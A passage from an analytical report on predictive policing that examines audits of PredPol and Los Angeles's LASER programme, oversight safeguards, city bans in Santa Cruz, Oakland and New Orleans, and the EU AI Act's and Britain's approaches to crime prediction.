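A crime model can also reveal how police have behaved. Mayson reports that some developers of court risk tools found that past arrests and misdemeanour convictions were less predictive for Black people than for others. If police arrest one group for conduct they overlook in another, an arrest reflects the person's conduct less and police behaviour more. An auditor can ask any vendor of a person-based tool to check for this, using data the vendor already has.

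Some abolitionists are trying to build tools for their own work. Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Abolition?*, worked with people who practise restorative and transformative justice, both of which aim to repair harm without punishment. They interviewed nine practitioners in the United States, then brought six of them together in small groups to imagine how technology might help them mediate a conflict. From this, the researchers drew up twelve questions for judging a language model's output, including whether it avoids words such as "punishment" and whether it helps practitioners look for alternatives when official channels would cause more harm.

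The 2025 paper describes a plan to give several commercial models realistic tasks, run each task ten times, and have annotators compare the answers and rate them against the practitioners' values. It has no results yet. Its models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are already out of date, but the questions would work just as well on newer ones.

The practitioners mostly wanted help with paperwork, such as agendas, emails and educational material, and did not ask for software that deals directly with the people in a dispute. One said that funders ask how many people a programme has helped and whether reoffending has fallen, and that practitioners often can't answer. Better records could help settle whether restorative justice and similar programmes work.

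They also carry a risk, because the practitioners' list of uses includes keeping transcripts of sessions, in which people may admit to serious crimes. Chicago's scores reached prosecutors through ordinary arrest reports, and a prosecutor would find a transcript far more useful than a score. Before the first session, anyone who funds such a tool should settle who can demand the records.

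## Keeping the tool under oversight

A cleaner dataset or a limit on unequal patrols helps only while the department keeps using it, and a council can't tell from a patrol map whether the department still does. Reformers therefore want oversight rules that make police explain a tool, let outsiders check it, and give someone the power to stop it. The R Street Institute puts predictive policing in its "adopt with caution" category and wants the safeguards in place before a department starts using a tool, since adding them later doesn't help people the tool has already harmed.

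### What each safeguard can do

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. A department publishes which tools it uses, what data go in, which crimes they forecast and who sees the results. This can reveal that a forecast relies on drug arrests, but it can't stop the department from using that forecast. How much is disclosed also depends on how the rules define a tool. A 2022 law requires New York City's agencies to list their algorithmic tools every year. In Vital City's *How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York*, a former director of analytics at the New York Police Department (NYPD) points out that the list omits the department's licence plate readers and its trial of software that reviews body camera footage.

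Open code lets an outsider rerun a forecast and see what produced it. R Street favours risk terrain modelling partly for this reason. Researchers at Rutgers University developed the method, which scores places by physical features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant properties, so anyone can see why a block ranks high. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that in Newark, New Jersey, the method linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots, and a housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to develop. PredPol's developers published their formula too, but neither a published formula nor open code shows which settings a department chose or where its officers went.

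Before a police department buys a forecasting tool, an impact assessment estimates who would bear its effects. The vendor can run the forecast on last year's records and compare the chosen squares with census data, which could reveal a disparity before officers stop anyone because of the forecast. But someone has to act on the result. PredPol's founders helped find the disparity in the Indianapolis study, but when The Markup asked about it, the company's chief executive said the company had not changed its algorithm, because the fairer version would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The company had not given the study to its police customers either. His reason is respectable, but the customers should have had the chance to weigh it.

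Independent audits compare a department's claims with its records. Their independence matters. Several researchers on the favourable Los Angeles field trial had a financial stake in PredPol. RAND had no such stake in the tool it tested in Shreveport, which the police department had built, and its randomised evaluation found no meaningful drop in property crime. R Street cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met the strongest standard of evidence. *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), a National Academies workshop summary, reports one speaker's proposal for an independent body to weigh the costs and benefits of such tools before police adopt them widely. Few councils could afford their own randomised trial, so it seems sensible for governments to share this work.

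Council approval can stop a tool, because elected members can refuse it, attach conditions or let it expire. But this works only if the tool comes before them. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that the city's police were getting PredPol for free. A rule that requires a vote only on large contracts would not cover such an arrangement.

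A right to challenge a score helps people whom police have scored by name, but not residents of a map square where software forecasts crime, because they have no individual score to dispute. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office began using an algorithm in 2011 to flag likely future offenders, some of them children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. The Markup cites a Tampa Bay Times investigation that counted more than 12,500 such checks. In 2024 the office settled a lawsuit, paid $105,000 to four residents, admitted violating their constitutional rights and permanently ended the programme. A right to see and dispute their scores might have helped the people it flagged years earlier.

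An auditor who has these powers, or can borrow them, should ask:

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| What is the tool for, and has it worked? | A written aim, and results from randomly chosen days or districts, analysed by someone with no stake in the tool |
| Which crimes does it forecast? | The current settings and a log of changes, not the sales material |
| How did each person or place get on the list? | A random sample of entries, with scores recalculated from the original records |
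| Where did officers go, and for how long? | Vehicle locations, checked against officers' activity logs |
| What did they do there? | Stops, searches, arrests, force and complaints, by race, inside and outside the target areas |
| Who else sees the results? | Access logs and data-sharing agreements |
| If the department is replacing a tool, what has changed? | A map of the old target areas laid over the new ones, with patrol hours for both |

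### Two programmes in Los Angeles

Los Angeles is an example of what happens when a police department faces most of these questions. The LAPD began using PredPol and Operation LASER in 2011. PredPol forecast vehicle theft and theft from vehicles, and eventually covered the whole city. LASER targeted gun violence, and its designers compared it to surgery, with violent offenders as the tumours. By 2018 the department had extended LASER to 16 of its 21 geographic areas.

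LASER had a list of people and a map of places. Analysts in each area scored candidates for the list. In the original version, a person got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, an arrest involving a handgun, and a violent crime on their record. Each "quality police contact" in the previous two years added one point. Staff explained that such a contact meant an interview card describing an incident with a gun. The twelve people with the most points became the area's "Chronic Offenders", and officers could receive a bulletin with each person's photograph, address and car.

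Those contact points could create a feedback loop for a single person. Suppose a gang member on probation has 10 points, too few to make the list. Officers interview him six times after shootings near his home, which raises his score to 16 and puts him on it. The department's materials described the bulletin as a tool for proactive police work, with a list of offenders to seek out. Officers now have a reason to look for him, and each new interview card may raise his score further.

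For the map, analysts drew boxes, called LASER Zones, around clusters of gun crime, and commanders approved them. Officers were to spend spare time in the zones, and, as with PredPol's squares, the department logged the minutes, which police call "dosage".

Residents knew little about the programmes, and R Street notes that basic facts emerged only after years of litigation over public records. Much of the pressure came from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, an abolitionist group based in Skid Row, which sued for records and published what it found. In May 2018 it released a critical report and asked the inspector general for a review, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The police commission, the civilian board that oversees the LAPD, held a special public meeting in July and ordered the review in August. The department had suspended the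 offender list by the end of that month.

### What the inspector general found

The inspector general asked for the programme's rules and received two documents. Neither defined a violent crime or explained how to decide who was a gang member or what to do about arrests that prosecutors had rejected. Staff then visited eight areas and found that each ran LASER its own way. Five chose people based on informal referrals from officers, two didn't use the points at all, and three had listed people whose only arrests were for property crime.

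The inspector general found that 112 of the 637 people in the database (18%) had zero points, apparently because some areas never calculated a score. Rahman, citing this review, writes that a fifth of the people on the lists had no past arrests. But a man with zero points might have had a long arrest record, so the figure isn't good evidence against LASER. Other findings in the review do count against the program. Only 255 people had a detailed score, and of those, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime and about half had no gun-related arrest.

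The racial figures are also less clear than Rahman suggests. Among the 233 people on the active list in August 2018, 31% were Black, 53% Latino and 15% White. Black people made up 34% of the LAPD's arrests for serious violence from 2012 to 2018, so the list roughly matched arrests. Rahman's figure of nearly half comes from a later report by the Coalition, and the two counts may cover different lists. As with Chicago's scores, a list that matches arrests carries over any bias in those arrests.

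The inspector general couldn't determine how LASER affected the people on the list. Staff classified 2,250 entries about them, but for about half they couldn't tell whether LASER had prompted the entry. Officers who went looking for someone on the list usually reported that they hadn't found him. The inspector general also searched for complaints and uses of force connected to someone being on the list, and found one complaint and one use of force in the less serious category.

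The inspector general's search covered only the 637 people in a database that the department created in 2017 and to which it never added all the earlier records. The search was too narrow to address the killings inside LASER Zones that Rahman reports, because the people who died might not have been on any list.

The patrol records were also flawed. In 2018 the department logged 138,498 hours in LASER Zones, but 51% came from parked, unmanned cars. Three zones contained a police building, and cars parked there may have accounted for up to a third of all the hours. Violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones and 4% outside them.

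Two systems that recorded the same PredPol patrols gave very different totals. In the Devonshire area, one showed 3,877 hours in a year and the other 901. In January 2019, officers made 24,247 visits to PredPol squares, and about 74% lasted less than a minute. One square got 458 visits because it included a police facility. Most visits were probably cars driving past, which suggests that PredPol imposed less on residents than critics feared and helped them less than the department hoped. The inspector general concluded that the data could not show whether PredPol reduced crime.

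Before this review, the main evidence for LASER came from the consultancy that helped design it, which received $413,142 from the programme's federal grants. The consultancy credited LASER with cutting homicides in the Newton area by 56%, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. Homicides in a single area can vary widely from year to year. The department went on to use LASER in 15 more areas, but the inspector general knew of no study after the consultancy's.

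### The end of both programmes, and what came next

The inspector general recommended that the LAPD write formal guidelines, stop requiring a minimum number of names, tell people they were on the list and let them appeal, audit the data, and report to the public. The inspector general didn't recommend ending either programme. A month later, in April 2019, the LAPD dropped the list. Courthouse News reported that the department would also rework its strategies for concentrating officers in high-crime areas. The LAPD stopped using PredPol in April 2020 and announced Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing the same month.

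In *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department*, a guidebook to the new framework, Hackman, Medina and colleagues (2021) set three goals: to increase trust, reduce crime and help victims. They concede that strategies based only on suppression can leave neighbourhoods "feeling over-policed, singled out, and unnerved". Area commanders are to be held as accountable for public sentiment and how fairly officers treat people as for crime figures. Planning in each area has three main parts: neighbourhood policing, location-based enforcement and a focus on victims.

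Reformers can point to real changes. For years the LAPD kept a list of people under almost no written rules, but it dropped the list less than a year after a public body started asking about it. The new framework is not built around a forecasting product, and it has no points or quota of twelve names. If commanders do lose standing when residents distrust them, that gives them a stronger incentive than any of the inspector general's recommendations about databases.

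The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition thinks oversight renewed data-driven policing. Its *Data-Driven Policing* says that the group had demanded abolition, and that the department instead found new reasons to collect data, now in the name of transparency and fairness. The Coalition's *Letter to LAPC Regarding Data-Informed Community Policing* (2020) told the police commission of its "grave concern". *Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing (DICFP)*, from Architecture of Surveillance, a critical guide to the LAPD's systems, calls the DICFP framework many of the same elements "renamed and reorganized", and claims that it still targets people as well as places.

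The guidebook supports part of this reading. Hackman and colleagues say the department had been moving towards the framework since 2009, with the federal money that also started LASER, and they credit the framework with a decade of falling crime. One of the ten authors seems also to have co-written the 2012 report that compared LASER to surgery. "Neighborhood Engagement Areas" have probably replaced LASER Zones. According to Architecture of Surveillance's *Neighborhood Engagement Areas (NEAs)*, the guidebook defines these as places where an area's own intelligence centre finds that crime has risen over the past year.

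There is good evidence that the department kept targeting places, but much weaker evidence that it still targets people in the same way. The record lacks a comparison of actual policing in the old and new areas. If most Neighborhood Engagement Areas are where the LASER Zones were, and get as many patrol hours and stops, the Coalition is right about what matters most to residents, regardless of the guidebook's language about trust. The commission could settle this with data the department already collects.

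The Coalition's broader objection is that oversight gives police a reason to gather more information. That fits some of what happened. The inspector general recommended that the offender database record more about each listed person, including their race and why police had listed them. Auditors need those facts to check for bias, but police could also use them to build a better watchlist. The objection is much weaker against logs of patrol cars, because those record what officers do.

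It's also hard to say that oversight achieved nothing when the Coalition itself used it. The group asked for the audit and has attended the commission's meetings for years, though it says it goes to protest and to "expose the façade" of civilian oversight. Perhaps the fairest conclusion is that formal oversight alone would have produced a better-documented LASER, and that public pressure ended the programme. An inspector general can find that a list has no rules, but residents who reject the list altogether have more reason to keep asking why it exists.

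### Two audits from outside

Audits don't always need the department's permission. The Markup and Gizmodo found links on the LAPD's website to unsecured cloud storage, where PredPol had left millions of forecasts for dozens of police departments. For the 2021 analysis, The Markup used 5.9 million of those forecasts, from 38 American cities and counties. It ranked each jurisdiction's census block groups, areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, by number of predictions and compared the most-targeted 5% with the whole jurisdiction.

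In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted areas had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. On average, the Black share was 28% higher in those areas, the Latino share 16% higher and the White share 17% lower. Poorer households were also over-represented. However, the relationship between predictions and residents' demographics was fairly weak. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that predictions rise in step with an area's Black share, the median city scored 0.16.

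In The Markup's city-level figures, Black people made up 6.0% of residents in Los Angeles's most-targeted areas and 4.5% of the city's residents, based on deliberately low population estimates. That gap is far smaller than Portage's. Block groups are also larger than PredPol's squares, so a forecast for a shopping centre car park was counted as targeting the people who lived around it. In Los Angeles, the inspector general found that the busiest PredPol squares were mostly in business areas. But where The Markup could look at single blocks, predictions in mainly White areas usually fell on the blocks with more Black or Latino residents.

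The company replied that some areas got more predictions because people there reported more crime. The analysis can't rule this out because its only benchmark was population. But it found customers ignoring the company's advice not to forecast offences that depend on officers' discretion. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug crime. Neither the company nor its customers were checking that the advice was followed. The company said police agencies make their own decisions about how to use the software.

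Reporters could learn much less about what officers did. They made more than 100 requests for records, but most agencies gave them nothing. In the 11 departments that shared arrest data, arrests in forecast areas were about as common on days without a prediction as on days with one. Officers may often have ignored the map, as they seem to have done in Los Angeles. But officers in the jurisdiction Jabri studied didn't ignore it, and arrests changed, so an auditor can't assume that officers everywhere ignore the tool and that it is therefore harmless.

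### Was PredPol accurate?

To test accuracy, an auditor has to know which squares officers visited, because a patrol might have prevented the predicted crime. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, gave The Markup's reporters enough of this data. Its police had hardly used the software, so few predictions had to be excluded. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes how the reporters took 23,760 predictions from ten months of 2018, removed the 129 whose squares a patrol had visited, and counted a hit when someone reported the predicted type of crime in the right place during the right shift. They enlarged the squares from 500 to 600 feet a side so that some near misses would count as hits.

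Fewer than 100 predictions were right, a success rate below half a percent.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes the software predicted | 20 | 8 |
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Share of predictions that were right | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The headline figure makes the software look worse than it was. A robbery on a given block during a given shift is rare, so almost any forecast of one will be wrong. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 465 of the enlarged squares. If the 139 robberies and assaults had been spread evenly across those squares and over the period, a randomly chosen square would have had a robbery or assault during an 11-hour shift about 0.05% of the time. By that rough estimate, the software did about twelve times better than chance for robbery and assault, and two or three times better for burglary.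 The Markup described the software as slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which is fair only for burglary.

Software should have to do better than chance, because officers already know where crime clusters. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a thesis that her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. In Plainfield, the software named 80 squares a day and still missed 90% of the 336 crimes of the kinds it covered. The town paid $20,500 for the first year, and a police captain told The Markup that a summer mentoring programme might have been a better use of the money. The company's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant praising a prediction that came within ten feet of a robbery, but the captain said he wasn't familiar with the incident. An auditor should give testimonials no weight, and should value audits like The Markup's, because it published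 the code and data so that others could check the result.

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers, began acquiring some of its intellectual property and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol software. SoundThinking said it had not bought the crime prediction code. But it had owned the forecasting tool HunchLab since 2018, and R Street says it now includes prediction in a wider set of products. A department could therefore have moved from one forecasting company to another without a council vote.

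### American rules in 2026

The strongest local rules are surveillance ordinances. Santa Clara County in California passed one in 2016, and Seattle and Oakland followed. They generally require police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology and get approval from elected officials before using it. Whether they cover patrol forecasts depends on how each ordinance defines surveillance, because forecasting software analyzes crime reports rather than watching people. New York City's POST Act of 2020 requires the NYPD to publish its policies and take public comments, but it doesn't require the City Council's approval.

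An oversight law can produce useful evidence even if it gives no one the power to veto a tool. As part of a transparency requirement under the POST Act, the NYPD tested weapon scanners, which the mayor had already praised, in the subway for a month. The scanners found 12 knives and no guns, and raised 118 false alarms.

States have mostly regulated police technologies other than predictive policing. Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (June 2026) reported that the United States had no consistent national framework for police use of AI. California and Utah had passed laws requiring officers to disclose when they use generative AI to write reports. More than a dozen states had rules on related technologies such as facial recognition, drones and licence plate readers, but neither these rules nor the California and Utah laws cover how a department should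 check a patrol forecast.

The federal government has rules that resemble the full set of safeguards, but they don't apply to city police departments. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies how to manage "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to start testing such systems before use, assessing their impact, monitoring them, and giving people a way to appeal. A city council could copy these requirements, but should drop "principal basis" from the definition, because any department can say that a forecast is only one of the things its commanders consider.

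The federal government has retreated from the legal standard that would have given a bias audit the most force. Under that standard, called disparate impact, a practice that falls much more heavily on one race can be unlawful even if nobody intended it. Justice Department regulations applied it to police departments that took federal grants, but after a 2001 Supreme Court ruling only the government could enforce them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed the standard from its regulations. An auditor who finds that a forecast doubles patrols in Black neighbourhoods can no longer expect a federal regulator to act on that finding alone. A council that wants a disparity to have consequences has to write a limit into its own contract or ordinance.

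Congress hasn't filled the gap. In 2024 a group of Democrats asked the Justice Department to stop funding predictive policing until recipients could show they wouldn't use it to discriminate. In a letter that Tuccille quotes in the libertarian magazine Reason, members of Congress say evidence is mounting that these tools "do not reduce crime". That claim is too strong in general, given Jabri's results, though it fits the Shreveport trial.

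The most recent proposals come from people who want to keep the technology. In July 2026, the R Street Institute asked for independent evidence before taxpayers pay, open models in place of proprietary ones, bias audits, and an officer's judgement behind every decision. The former NYPD analyst writing in Vital City would instead start by using AI on reforms that have stalled. It could search old 911 calls for ones that didn't need police, and pick out clips of good and bad conduct from body cameras, which by 2019 were recording about two years' worth of video every week. Each use would begin as a pilot with a published evaluation.

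Critical Resistance's questions lead to different judgements of these two uses. Sending more calls to civilians would reduce the work police do, and New York could do much more of this, since its programme has diverted only about 0.01% of calls while Minneapolis diverts 9%. Reviewing camera footage would give the police another tool, even if its purpose is to watch officers. The NYPD's record is a reason for caution about this second use, because it announced a trial of footage-review software in 2023 and has published no results.

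For a council without an inspector general or a newsroom to help it, the contract may be the most practical place to put these rules. The contract can end after a year unless an independent evaluator finds a benefit. Its terms on patrol logs and disparities should apply to any system that uses past data to direct patrols, so that renaming the product or programme doesn't restart the process.

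## Banning the tool

A contract binds one department and one vendor until it expires. A ban is meant to last longer and reach further, but laws that people call bans differ a great deal. Some cover forecasts of places as well as people, the European Union's covers only some scores for people, and one Californian ban lets the council approve any tool it likes if it makes the right findings. Before supporting a ban, a councillor should ask:

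- Which predictions does it cover?
- Whom does it bind? A rule for city staff doesn't stop a state agency or a charity from making the same prediction and phoning it in.
- What are the exceptions, and who can use them?
- What happens to the patrols, the data and the money?

Drafters usually deal with the first three questions and leave out the last.

### Three American cities

Santa Cruz was among the first American cities to adopt predictive policing, and it became the first to ban it when its council voted unanimously in June 2020 (Los Angeles Times, *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing*, 2020). New Orleans followed that December and Oakland a month later.

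| | Santa Cruz | New Orleans | Oakland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of places | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Forecasts of offenders | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Forecasts of victims | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Software that only maps past crime | Not exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Who must obey | City departments and staff | City officials and bodies | City departments and staff |
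| How a tool could return | A council resolution | A new ordinance | A new ordinance |

The definition in *Chapter 9.85* (2020) of the Santa Cruz city code is very broad. It covers any software used to predict information or trends about crime "in the past or future". Read literally, that includes a spreadsheet an analyst uses to project next month's burglaries.

The prohibition is much softer. It applies only until the council approves a tool by resolution, after finding that the tool meets peer-reviewed research, protects everyone's civil rights and "will not perpetuate bias". PredPol's developers could have cited their Los Angeles trial for the first condition. The last is harder to meet, but the code doesn't specify a measure of bias. Since the usual measures of fairness conflict, a council that wanted a tool could probably find a measure that the tool passed. Santa Cruz in effect has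 a strict approval rule, so copying it would not give a councillor a permanent prohibition.

Santa Cruz police were also no longer using predictive policing when the city banned it. According to KQED, they had dropped it in 2017, when Andy Mills took over as chief and promised a more community-focused approach. The ban therefore can't show what happens to stops or crime when a council takes away software that officers are using.

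Oakland's ban is stricter. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) covers algorithms that use existing data to forecast places or times with a high risk of crime, or people likely to be connected to a crime. Staff may not obtain, keep, request or use such a tool or information that comes from one. If staff receive such information without requesting it, they must destroy it and report the incident to the city's privacy commission, unless the law requires them to keep evidence that could clear someone.

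The council justified the ban by pointing to arrest data, which it said can carry racist policing into the forecast. But the ban also covers forecasts built only from burglaries that victims report. I think that's sensible, though a vendor might call it unfair, because a city that banned only tools trained on arrests would have to check every vendor's inputs, and The Markup found PredPol customers ignoring the company's own advice about which crimes to forecast.

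The exemption for maps of past crime is more troublesome. Oakland lets police keep software used solely to chart or map past crime, such as heat maps. Police need to know where crimes happened, but a commander who sends tonight's patrols to the darkest patch on the map is also making a forecast, just a cruder one. The density maps in Semsar and colleagues' Baltimore simulation were heat maps of this kind, and the long-term version usually did worse on both racial measures than PredPol's formula, which Oakland's ban would forbid.

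A wide definition can also stop uses that critics of the police might welcome. In Santa Cruz, a city department would need a council resolution to use a list like the one behind Chicago's offer of jobs and therapy, even if the police never saw it. On a literal reading, an auditor working for the city would also need a resolution to rerun an old forecast to look for bias. A drafter could avoid both problems by exempting independent research and services that share nothing with the police.

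The remedies also differ. In Santa Cruz, someone harmed by a violation can ask a court to stop it, but must first give the city ninety days to fix it, and the code provides no damages. Oakland allows damages of at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Someone who was on an unlawful list for a year could claim $36,500. A resident of a forecast square would have a harder time, because the right belongs to people "subjected to" the technology or whose information the city obtained, and a map of squares does not identify individuals.

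### What happened in New Orleans

New Orleans is the best place to see how a ban holds up, because the mayor and the police tried to undo it. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* reports that the council voted 6–1 to prohibit facial recognition, predictive policing, software that tracks people by features such as clothing, and devices that intercept phone calls. City officials could not use these technologies or any information derived from them.

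The bill's first draft would also have required approval, oversight and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system. The Lens later reported that the sponsor removed those provisions at the request of the police. That left the city with a ban and hardly any way to check whether officials obeyed it.

It was also unclear what the ban covered. The city had owned a product called Motorola CommandCentral Predictive, and the mayor had a programme for identifying high-risk residents, but The Lens could not establish whether the ban's definition applied to them. A council should therefore attach a list of the tools it means to end, with the date on which each must be switched off.

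In 2022, with violent crime rising, Mayor LaToya Cantrell's administration proposed an ordinance that would have allowed exceptions to the bans on all four technologies. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, wanted to use all of them. Council members objected that the draft gave these powers to the whole city government, which had already used its cameras to dispute a worker's compensation claim. That July, the council passed a narrower version by 5 votes to 2. It restored facial recognition for listed crimes but, as The Times-Picayune (2022) reported, kept the ban on predictive policing.

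In August the council added limits on facial recognition, including quarterly reports on how often police asked for a search and whether an arrest followed. It had also planned to require a judge's approval for each search, but dropped the requirement after the judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them.

Officers got around the facial recognition rules by relying on outside organizations, and police could do the same with any banned tool, including predictive software. Before 2020, the police denied using facial recognition while sending pictures to a state agency that ran the searches for them. Later, a non-profit called Project NOLA put up its own cameras around the city. For two years, its system compared passers-by with a list of wanted people and sent possible matches to officers through an app, despite the city's policy, according to French (2025). Superintendent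 Anne Kirkpatrick told Michigan Public (2025) that she paused the alerts in April 2025 because they might violate the ordinance.

Two council members then wrote a bill to expand police use of facial recognition. One of them withdrew it in September 2025 after several postponements, as Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported.

New Orleans's ban on predictive policing outlasted a mayor's attempt to loosen it, but its ban on facial recognition, a tool police wanted more, lasted about a year and a half. A private group could supply forecasts as easily as Project NOLA supplied facial recognition alerts. The city had rightly forbidden officials to use such information, but the alerts still ran for two years. To make such a rule work, a council should ask every year which outside organizations send information to its officers and what software produced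 it.

### The European prohibition

The most important ban, in the European Union's AI Act, is also the narrowest. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited selling or using an AI system to predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing someone's personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, behaviour or movements. The ban doesn't apply when a tool supports a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked directly to a crime.

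The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain the reasoning, which is that the authorities should judge people on what they have done. The guidelines include three examples that police should expect to be illegal or probably illegal:

- A system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.
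- A tax authority's tool that looks for likely criminals using facts such as dual nationality and number of children.
- A police tool that rates children as likely offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score.

The ban doesn't cover place-based prediction, because a forecast for an area doesn't normally assess any individual. The Commission gives the example of a system that scores districts for burglary or knife crime and helps police decide where to patrol. PredPol would therefore be legal under Article 5. The ban applies to such a system only if it uses the area's score in a prediction about a person, for instance by rating a man as a likely burglar partly because of his address.

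This follows from the purpose of the law, but it leaves out much of the harm. If an officer searches a man because he is standing in a forecast square, the officer, not the software, has made the prediction about him, so a ban on machine profiling can't cover it.

It's also hard to say whether the ban covers tools that score people. Police could argue that a score based on arrests isn't based solely on profiling. The guidelines require any such extra element to be "real, substantial and meaningful", and leave the rest to case-by-case judgement. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding. Chicago's 2013 pilot is hard to classify because its model used records of who had been arrested together. That resembles the example of the children, but an arrest is also a recorded fact about a suspected crime. Operation LASER might have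 fallen outside the ban altogether, because the law covers AI systems and LASER's analysts added up points.

The EU's ban is weak mainly because it covers only predictions of offending based "solely" on profiling, so a police department can still combine a profile with other information. Fair Trials, a criminal justice group, had called for a broader ban on police and courts using AI to predict, profile or assess anyone's likelihood of offending. The European Parliament had also voted by 377 to 248 for a report that opposed predictive AI in policing.

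Police tools that narrowly escape the ban are supposed to face strict duties instead. The Act classes systems for assessing someone's risk of offending as "high-risk", so trained staff must oversee them and be able to stop them. But in July 2026 the EU delayed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Until then, a police force whose tool is just outside the ban is constrained mainly by data protection and criminal procedure law. A plain patrol map seems to escape the high-risk duties as well, since that category covers risk assessments of people.

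The same package added two prohibitions to Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Neither changes the rule on crime prediction.

Enforcement has been slow. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, dates penalties from 2 August 2025, but AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) gives August 2026 as the start of national regulators' fining powers. AI Law Wiki found no reported enforcement of any of the prohibitions by April 2026. No court had by then tested what "solely" means for a police force.

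Older law has had more effect in at least one case. Dutch probation officers used the tool OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk that people would reoffend. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that an investigation found the tool misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. The justice ministry told the probation service to fix it or stop using it. The Commission's guidelines had cited a study of OxRec when describing what such systems could offer the police.

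The Forum also points out that the Act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security, and that the guidelines don't define the boundary between national security and policing. A vendor that sells one product for both purposes must comply, but a security service with its own tool doesn't have to.

### The British dispute

Britain left the EU before the Act and has no equivalent ban. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that 32 British police forces had used place-based tools and 11 had used tools that predict or profile individuals. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* argues that the systems rely on biased data and breach Britain's human rights obligations, and calls on the government to ban them.

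On those figures, copying Article 5(1)(d) in Britain would affect at most 11 forces, and perhaps none if their scores included criminal records. The 32 forces with place-based tools could keep using them.

Amnesty's evidence comes from information requests, public records and interviews with residents, experts and organisers. It is good evidence of how widely police use the tools and how people experience being policed, but weaker evidence that the tools caused the policing. Amnesty's map shows which technology a local force uses alongside its stop and search rate, but a force with a high rate may have had a high rate before it bought any software.

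Open Rights Group's *End Pre-Crime* campaign also calls for a ban, and asks supporters to write to their councils. Its slogan is that people have a right to be "presumed innocent, not predicted guilty". In 2025 the group objected to a government project that it said would use personal data on hundreds of thousands of people to predict who might kill. The slogan fits that project well, but it fits patrol maps less well because they don't predict that anyone is guilty. Purves's argument about unfair burdens on innocent residents is a better objection to patrol maps. British councils don't run police forces, so a council vote for a ban would be mostly symbolic, although a council can review which of its own records it passes to the police.

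The Green MP Siân Berry proposed banning predictive policing through an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. She argued that any such tool must rely on flawed data, but also that accuracy and bias are not the only objections. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing* quotes her as saying of these technologies, "At their heart, they infringe human rights." Someone who holds that view has no reason to wait for a better test before supporting a ban.

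Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, does ask for tests. In Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the group calls existing predictive algorithms discriminatory, but its demands would regulate police AI in general:

- Police must be open about the AI they use.
- Binding rules must limit the data that goes in.
- Independent testers must examine each system before police use it and keep checking afterwards, with a ban on any they find unsafe or discriminatory.
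- A named person must answer for every decision that AI assists.
- Officers must understand the tool's limits and their own legal duties.
- Every system must leave a record that an auditor can trace.
- People affected must be told, and be able to challenge the decision.
- An independent regulator must enforce all this.

In practice, Amnesty and Liberty disagree about who has to prove what. Amnesty would stop the tools now. Liberty would stop a tool if a tester found against it, so the result would depend on the test. A regulator who checked only whether a forecast was equally accurate everywhere might approve one that sent most patrols to Black neighbourhoods. Liberty's demands would be stronger if they included a limit on the resulting disparity in stops.

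The experience of Avon and Somerset Police offers some support for both reform and abolition. Liberty reports that the force stopped using two risk-scoring models after several years because they were inaccurate and "not fit for operational use". It hadn't told the public, though an ethics committee had warned in 2016 that it must. The force said it had an ethics group to review its AI, but a 2023 records request showed that the group had never met, because nobody had identified a model with potential ethical issues. Independent testing before use might have caught the errors years earlier. A supporter of a ban can reply that people were subject to the scores for all those years while the safeguard was only nominal.

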